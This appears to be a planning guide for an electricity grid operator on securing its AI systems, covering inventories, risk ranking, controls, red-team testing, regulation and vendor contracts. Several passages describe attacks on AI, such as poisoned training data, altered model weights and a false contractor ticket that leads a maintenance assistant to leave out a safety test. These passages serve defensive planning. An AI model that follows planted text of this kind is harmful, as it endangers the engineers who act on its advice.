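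Starting from decisions is better than starting from models, because one model can serve several decisions of very different importance. An error in the electricity operator's load forecast can do serious harm in the control room, but little in a finance department that uses the forecast to estimate next month's revenue. For each decision, the list should name the person who makes it, how soon they need the model's answer, and what they would do without it.

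The first version of the list will have gaps. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) includes interviews with five organisations in insurance, banking and the media. Some were unaware that they used AI, and the others recognised the risks but had nobody who could assess them. Five interviews are too few to show how common these problems are.

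Staff also use AI tools that nobody has approved, which Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI. An engineer who pastes a fault log into a public chatbot and follows its advice has made a decision that depends on AI but will not appear in any purchasing record. A ban may make people hide what they do. Thapa and colleagues recommend offering approved tools that keep logs. The planner should also ask staff what they use, and will learn more if nobody gets into trouble for answering.

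### Trace the data, models, suppliers and computing capacity

For each decision on the list, the planner records everything the answer depends on. Software companies have long kept such inventories of the components in their programs, called bills of materials. The version for AI, sometimes shortened to AIBOM, adds models and data. An entry for the operator's cameras could look like this (all details are illustrative):

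| Item | Entry for the line-inspection cameras |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which insulators the crews repair first |
| Model | The supplier's pre-trained model and the operator's fine-tuned version, each with its version number and hash |
| Data | 8,000 labelled photographs, with the name of the labelling contractor; new drone pictures |
| Software and hardware | The program that runs the model, two graphics processors, the server's remote-management controller |
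| Who can change it | Two engineers, the contractor, and the supplier through updates |
| How to go back | Location of the last approved version; two hours to restore it |
| Who else uses it | The neighbouring grid has the same pre-trained model |

If the supplier announces a break-in, the operator can use the inventory to look up which decisions are affected and whom to call. Without it, the operator's engineers would have to search for the model while crews continue to act on its output.

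The tools for producing these inventories are still immature, according to Thapa and colleagues. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for software inventories, can already describe models and datasets, but the operator has to get the facts from its suppliers. The assistant's vendor may refuse to name its training data and can change the model the day after the operator completes the entry. "Unknown, vendor refused" is still worth recording, because the planner then knows to rely on limits and a fallback for that system.

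An inventory shows only where a component came from and whether anyone has changed it. Thapa and colleagues stress that this does not prove the component behaves safely. Access to the inventory also needs to be limited, because an intruder could use it to work out whose password to steal.

### Look for failures that spread

The last line of the camera entry records common-mode exposure. Suppose four neighbouring grids each hold a reserve of 100 megawatts (MW) and have agreed to help one another. On a cold evening, one grid's forecast is 150 MW too low, which leaves it 50 MW short. The other three have 300 MW to spare between them, so nobody loses power. If all four use the same compromised forecasting model, each is 50 MW short and none can help the others. Each operator's plan looked sound because it counted on help from the neighbouring grids.

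In a cascade, one failure causes the next. Thapa and colleagues describe a chain in which a poisoned forecast leads to a dispatch error, so the wrong power stations run. Protective switches then disconnect overloaded equipment, and the outage spreads to other services. The researchers add that AI-based protective systems could make a disturbance worse by reacting to one another.

They also argue that AI could make such chains too fast for people to interrupt. That speed would be less of a change for electricity, where automatic switches have always acted within a fraction of a second. It matters more whether the model's output triggers anything by itself. The operator's forecast goes to a control room, so a person has a chance to stop the chain at the second step.

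There is little evidence about failures cascading through AI. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues retained for their review, only 23 dealt with failures spreading between systems, while 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack and defence. These counts measure what has been published, not how often attacks or failures happen. A planner should treat the chain as plausible and take the easy precautions, such as asking the neighbours which models they use and holding some reserve that does not depend on those models.

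### Estimate the harm and rank the risks

Late forecasts and wrong forecasts need separate estimates. When a forecast is late, the control room can switch to its fallback, which costs money but is safe. It has no reason to switch when a forecast is wrong, because nobody knows that a precaution is necessary.

A simple ranking multiplies three numbers:

expected yearly loss = successful attacks a year × days undetected × loss a day.

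The operator applies this to false data in the load forecast, lost computing capacity and altered model weights. All figures are illustrative.

| Risk | Attacks a year | Days undetected | Loss a day | Expected yearly loss | Loss from one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False data | 0.1 | 90 | €20,000 | €180,000 | €1,800,000 |
| Lost computing capacity | 2 | 0.25 | €100,000 | €50,000 | €25,000 |
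| Altered weights | 0.02 | 30 | €50,000 | €30,000 | €1,500,000 |

False data comes first because it goes unnoticed for three months, even though it does the least damage per day. If the operator found it after 30 days, the expected loss would fall by €120,000 a year, to €60,000.

Lost capacity costs more per year on average than altered weights, but the operator can pay €25,000 twice a year out of its ordinary budget. A loss of €1.5 million once in 50 years could threaten a small company. An organisation should therefore look at the columns for both average and single losses, and decide separately what single loss it could not survive.

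The formula treats the day of discovery as the end of the loss, although switching to the fallback takes time. It also assumes the same loss every day, whereas a false forecast does most of its harm on cold evenings. Nor can it sensibly account for injuries. If the assistant omits a voltage test and an engineer touches a live line, a planner should not weigh that against a server bill. The operator can set a fixed rule, for example that nobody earths a line on the assistant's advice alone, and keep it wherever the threat ranks.

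### Why the frequencies are guesses

The ranking depends heavily on how often false data attacks succeed. If they succeed less than about once in 36 years, their expected loss drops below the €50,000 for lost capacity. The operator guessed once in ten years, but it has no good way to tell whether the true rate is closer to that or to once in 36.

Suppose the operator has found no such attack in five years. If attacks arrive at random with a frequency of *f* a year, the chance of none in five years is exp(−5*f*). This stays above 5% for any *f* up to about 0.6, so the operator's record is compatible with both frequencies and with much higher ones. To rule out a frequency above 0.028 with 95% confidence, the operator would need more than a hundred years without an attack, and its record would still omit any attacks it hadn't noticed.

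Published cases do not show how often attacks happen. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology report collected 23 case studies, some of them demonstrations rather than real attacks, and named the shortage of real cases as a limit on its conclusions. Several incidents have become public since then, but nobody can calculate a frequency from them without knowing how many organisations could have been hit. Attackers also adapt, so last year's frequency may not hold next year.

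If each frequency in the table could be five times too high or too low, the expected losses range from €36,000 to €900,000 for false data, from €10,000 to €250,000 for lost capacity and from €6,000 to €150,000 for altered weights. The ranges overlap so much that any of the three losses could be the largest. The planner should show these ranges to whoever approves the budget, because a single figure of €180,000 would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

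The ranking is still useful, because a decision about a particular control often needs much less precision than a ranking does.

### Choose controls

A different kind of control reduces each number in the formula. Prevention lowers the number of successful attacks, monitoring shortens the time they go undetected, and a fallback reduces the loss per day. Halving any one of these numbers halves the expected loss, so the cheapest one to halve usually comes first.

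Suppose a comparison with an independent forecast would cost €40,000 a year and reveal false data after 30 days instead of 90 (illustrative figures). It would avoid 60 days of losses per attack, or €1.2 million, so it would pay for itself if attacks succeeded more often than once in 30 years. The operator only needs to judge whether attacks are likely to succeed more often than that, not estimate their exact frequency. It can base this judgement on what an attacker would gain and who could reach the meter records.

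The same comparison would catch some altered weights. If it cut the time they go undetected from 30 days to 10, it would save another €20,000 a year. When the ranking is uncertain, controls that work against several attacks are the safest purchase, because they keep most of their value if the ranking is wrong. A tested fallback is the best example, because it helps whatever the cause.

Savings from different controls do not simply add up. Halving the frequency of attacks by protecting the meter records better would save €90,000 a year on its own, but only €30,000 once the comparison is in place. The planner should therefore recalculate the table after choosing each control.

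Allahbakhsh and colleagues group controls by whether they act on the servers and accounts, the material that reaches the model, what the model does, or the final outcome. For the false ticket about the voltage test, the controls would be a secure login for the ticket system, a rule that tickets never supply procedures, a program that checks the answer for the missing step, and an engineer who tests the line regardless of the answer. It is worth having controls at more than one of these points because the earlier ones can fail unnoticed.

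For actions that are dangerous or hard to reverse, Thapa and colleagues recommend bounded deployment, which means restricting in advance what a system may do, what it connects to and how far the consequences can reach. These limits also remove some of the system's benefit. For example, an assistant that may only read and advise cannot update a work order overnight, so an engineer has to do it.

### Test whether an attacker can defeat the system's purpose

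In a conventional penetration test, hired specialists try to break in, and success usually means obtaining something they should not have, such as an administrator's password. The operator could pass such a test even though a contractor's false ticket still causes the assistant to leave out a safety step. That attack requires no break-in, because contractors are supposed to write tickets.

In July 2026 Allahbakhsh and colleagues proposed a different measure of success. The testers win if they can make the system violate its purpose through behaviour that a learned model shapes, using only access that a realistic attacker would have. It does not matter which component they used, or whether they breached one at all. Their procedure has six steps, shown here for the assistant:

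1. Define a purpose precisely enough to test. "The assistant must be safe" is too vague. "It never gives earthing instructions without a voltage test" will do.
2. Identify the behaviour that serves this purpose, from the search for documents to the wording of the answer.
3. List the places where the assumed attacker can exert influence. A contractor can write tickets but cannot edit manuals.
4. Decide in advance what counts as failure and how serious it is.
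5. Run the scenario repeatedly.
6. Report the attacker's access, what the assistant did, how often, and what would prevent it.

There are five possible results. The attack may work, or it may work only under certain settings. The attack may influence the assistant without making it break the rule, for example if the assistant cites the false ticket but still includes the test. The assistant may make a mistake that no attacker caused, which is a matter for quality control. Or the testers may find nothing.

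A few failed test attacks are weak evidence that a system is secure. If 20 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failed attempts, and even those cover only the scenarios the testers thought of.

The proposal consists of an argument and a worked example, with no measured improvement over existing tests. Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that good penetration testers have always asked what a break-in would mean for the business. The change is still worth making because the test would include tickets, weather feeds and drone pictures, which a traditional contract might exclude. It should supplement the usual search for weak passwords and open ports.

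The operator can also test its controls directly. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples in training data to see whether the filters catch them. The operator could put a marked false reading into a copy of its meter records and measure how long the monitoring takes to raise an alarm. If it takes 70 days, the plan's estimate of 30 was too optimistic.

### Set review dates

Every entry in the plan needs an owner and a date. The operator could review frequencies and losses twice a year and run all the tests once a year. It should also hold a review immediately if a supplier replaces a model, a system gains the power to act without approval, or another grid operator reports an attack.

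Writing down what would change the ranking helps the next reviewer. For example, the planner might note beside the 0.1 for false data that one confirmed case at a comparable operator would raise that figure, and that moving the meters to authenticated readings would lower it. The reviewer can then see why the number was chosen and does not have to start again from a new guess.

### Whether to put integrity or availability first

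Two of the works behind this advice seem to disagree about whether integrity or availability is neglected. Banerjee and Aarne argue that market pressure already takes care of availability, while government and industry neglect integrity. Gu and colleagues argue that research on attacks against machine learning has concentrated on integrity and treated availability as a side issue.

The two claims are mostly compatible, because companies can spend heavily on keeping services running while researchers write mainly about wrong answers. The claims also use "integrity" and "availability" differently. The neglected integrity threats that Banerjee and Aarne describe are secret changes to a model or its training data, whereas most of the integrity research that Gu and colleagues have in mind concerns evasion, which leaves the model untouched. Banerjee and Aarne use availability to mean avoiding outages,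 while Gu and colleagues also count correct answers that take too much time or energy as availability failures.

They do disagree over whether availability still needs special effort. The market argument works best for a supplier whose customers notice an outage and can leave. A regional grid company usually has no competitor, so its customers cannot leave and pressure has to come from a regulator. But Gu and colleagues mostly show a gap in the literature, which does not prove a gap in protection, since engineers may set time limits without publishing papers about them. Neither work compares what organisations spend on the two properties with what they lose.

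The attention other people pay to a risk is a poor guide to its size. The operator ranks false data first in its table because of the 90 days, while a company that sells live translation might well rank lost capacity first. But there are fewer finished products to buy for a neglected risk, so the operator should expect to build and test more of that defence itself.

### What rules and guidance require in late 2026

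Article 15 of the EU AI Act imposes the most direct legal duty. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, an EU training text, summarises it as requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the system's purpose. The article also requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. It names poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, crafted inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. It does not name attacks that waste computation, although its general duty to resist attempts to alter a system's performance arguably covers them.

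This duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

The listed uses include safety components in the supply of electricity. A load forecast or a document assistant may not count as one, so the operator needs legal advice on each system. The duty generally applies to a system that was on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A buyer who wants this protection now should put it in the contract.

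Other EU laws apply alongside the Act. The same training text lists the data protection regulation (GDPR), which requires security in proportion to the risk and would cover household meter readings. It also lists the NIS2 directive, under which member states set cybersecurity rules for important services, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets requirements for products with digital components. The operator should not wait until 2027 to secure its meter data.

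Guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary. Its attack taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives buyers and suppliers common names for attacks, which helps them write test plans, but it cannot rank the risks to a particular organisation. The Cyber AI Profile, which NIST released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Its three parts cover securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and countering attackers who use AI. A planner concerned with attacks on AI systems should start with the first part.

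*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA and agencies from several other countries published in December 2025, fits the operator's situation most closely. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as switches in a substation. The agencies give four principles, which add no legal obligations: understand AI, consider carefully whether to use it for the task, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe failure.

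Thapa and colleagues find that principles of this kind often stop before they become procedures, so the operator has to write the procedures itself.

### Government-led attack exercises

Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government pay for friendly teams to attack leading AI companies regularly. Specialists from the intelligence services would try to break into the infrastructure, and private companies that specialise in machine-learning security would try to poison the models. They separate the two tasks because few people are good at both.

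Banerjee and Aarne's precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on US military networks and critical infrastructure. The defences proved inadequate, and the two writers credit this result with starting the reforms that led to US Cyber Command, which did not begin work until 2010.

Such exercises would find weaknesses that a company's own staff overlook, and senior managers find a successful attack harder to ignore than a written warning. But because the work is divided between two separate exercises, both could miss the step from a stolen account to the right training files, which may be the hardest part of a real attack. An agency that breaks into foreign computers also has a conflict of interest, since it may prefer to keep a newly found flaw secret. The rules should require the testers to tell the company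 everything they find.

The exercises would be aimed at AI developers, so a grid company would benefit only indirectly. It may get more from tests in a realistic copy of an energy system. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure* describes AI-FORTS, a US Energy Department programme whose three priorities include protecting the AI used in energy systems. One of its projects, STAISYS, evaluates AI in simulated energy infrastructure. But the project with the most concrete published results uses AI to detect cyber threats rather than protecting the AI itself.

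### A centre for sharing threat information

Banerjee and Aarne also want the US Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre through which AI developers and national security agencies would warn each other about attacks. Several industries already have a centre of this kind, called an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC).

The strongest case for sharing incident reports may be statistical. One operator needs over a hundred years without an attack to rule out a frequency of 0.028 attacks a year, but 22 similar operators could together gather the same evidence in five. This assumes that all of them can detect the attack and report it honestly. It also assumes that attacks are independent, so operators who share a supplier add less information than the same number of operators with separate suppliers.

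A centre limited to AI developers and security agencies would not collect these figures. Utilities, banks and hospitals would have to take part, because they see the effects of a wrong answer. They may hesitate, since a report could expose them to lawsuits or reveal their weaknesses.

*White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes a United States organisation similar to this one, Gold Eagle, through which AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate the repair of software flaws. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that participation is voluntary and that the clearinghouse deals with flaws discovered by AI. Gold Eagle would help the operator repair a vulnerable server, but it would not alert the operator that somebody is poisoning photographs of insulators.

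Organising the defence is another difficulty. Experts worry that a new White House task force on AI could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA, the agency that normally deals with them (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*). CISA does help to run Gold Eagle, and it has set up ANCHOR-CI, a group of advisory councils for infrastructure owners. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes the group as a channel for sharing information about new threats. Sharing information about attacks on AI through an existing channel might be quicker than founding another centre.

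A more ambitious proposal would make AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. Johnson (2026) writes in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that this would give the industry access to a range of federal services and tools. The designation could bring developers into the same arrangements as utilities, but an operator would still need a contract that gives it the right to inspect a vendor's model.

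### Contract terms for buyers of AI services

The operator cannot inspect or repair the assistant, so it must control it mainly through the contract. Thapa and colleagues call for evidence from vendors, control over updates, and the ability to isolate or roll back a component. The table lists terms to negotiate that address these needs and the operator's other gaps. The time periods in the table are illustrative.

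| Term | What it gives the buyer | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A component inventory, with test results and known gaps | Entries for the operator's own inventory | The vendor may regard its data sources as secret |
| 30 days' notice of a model change, and the right to keep the old version for 90 days | Time to repeat the tests | Urgent security fixes cannot wait, and running old versions costs money |
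| Notice within 24 hours of a suspected compromise, including one at a subcontractor | An early switch to the fallback | The vendor may fear false alarms and bad publicity |
| Logs and model versions kept for 12 months and available to investigators | Evidence after an incident | Logs contain sensitive questions and need protection themselves |
| Permission to run attack tests | Tests of the system's purpose without a breach of contract | The vendor will want to exclude servers that other customers share |
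| Limits on response time for the slowest 1% of answers, and on tokens and spending per question | Protection against slow or expensive answers | A strict limit can cut off a long answer |
| The right to switch off AI features and take the data elsewhere | A working fallback and a way out | Some products no longer work without the AI |

The notice periods should begin when the vendor suspects a problem, because confirming it could take weeks. The operator should also specify a phone number for each side and test both numbers by calling them at night.

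A large vendor may refuse to negotiate with a regional grid company. Several operators could buy together to gain more influence, but they would then all depend on the same model, so they should at least choose different fallbacks. An operator that gets none of these terms can still use the service for tasks where a wrong answer does little harm.

Compensation clauses deserve less effort than the rest. Vendors often limit what they owe to a share of the fees, and the assistant costs the operator about $60 a month. At a loss of €100,000 a day, even a full refund of a month's fees would cover less than a minute, whereas a warning on the first morning could prevent most of that day's loss.
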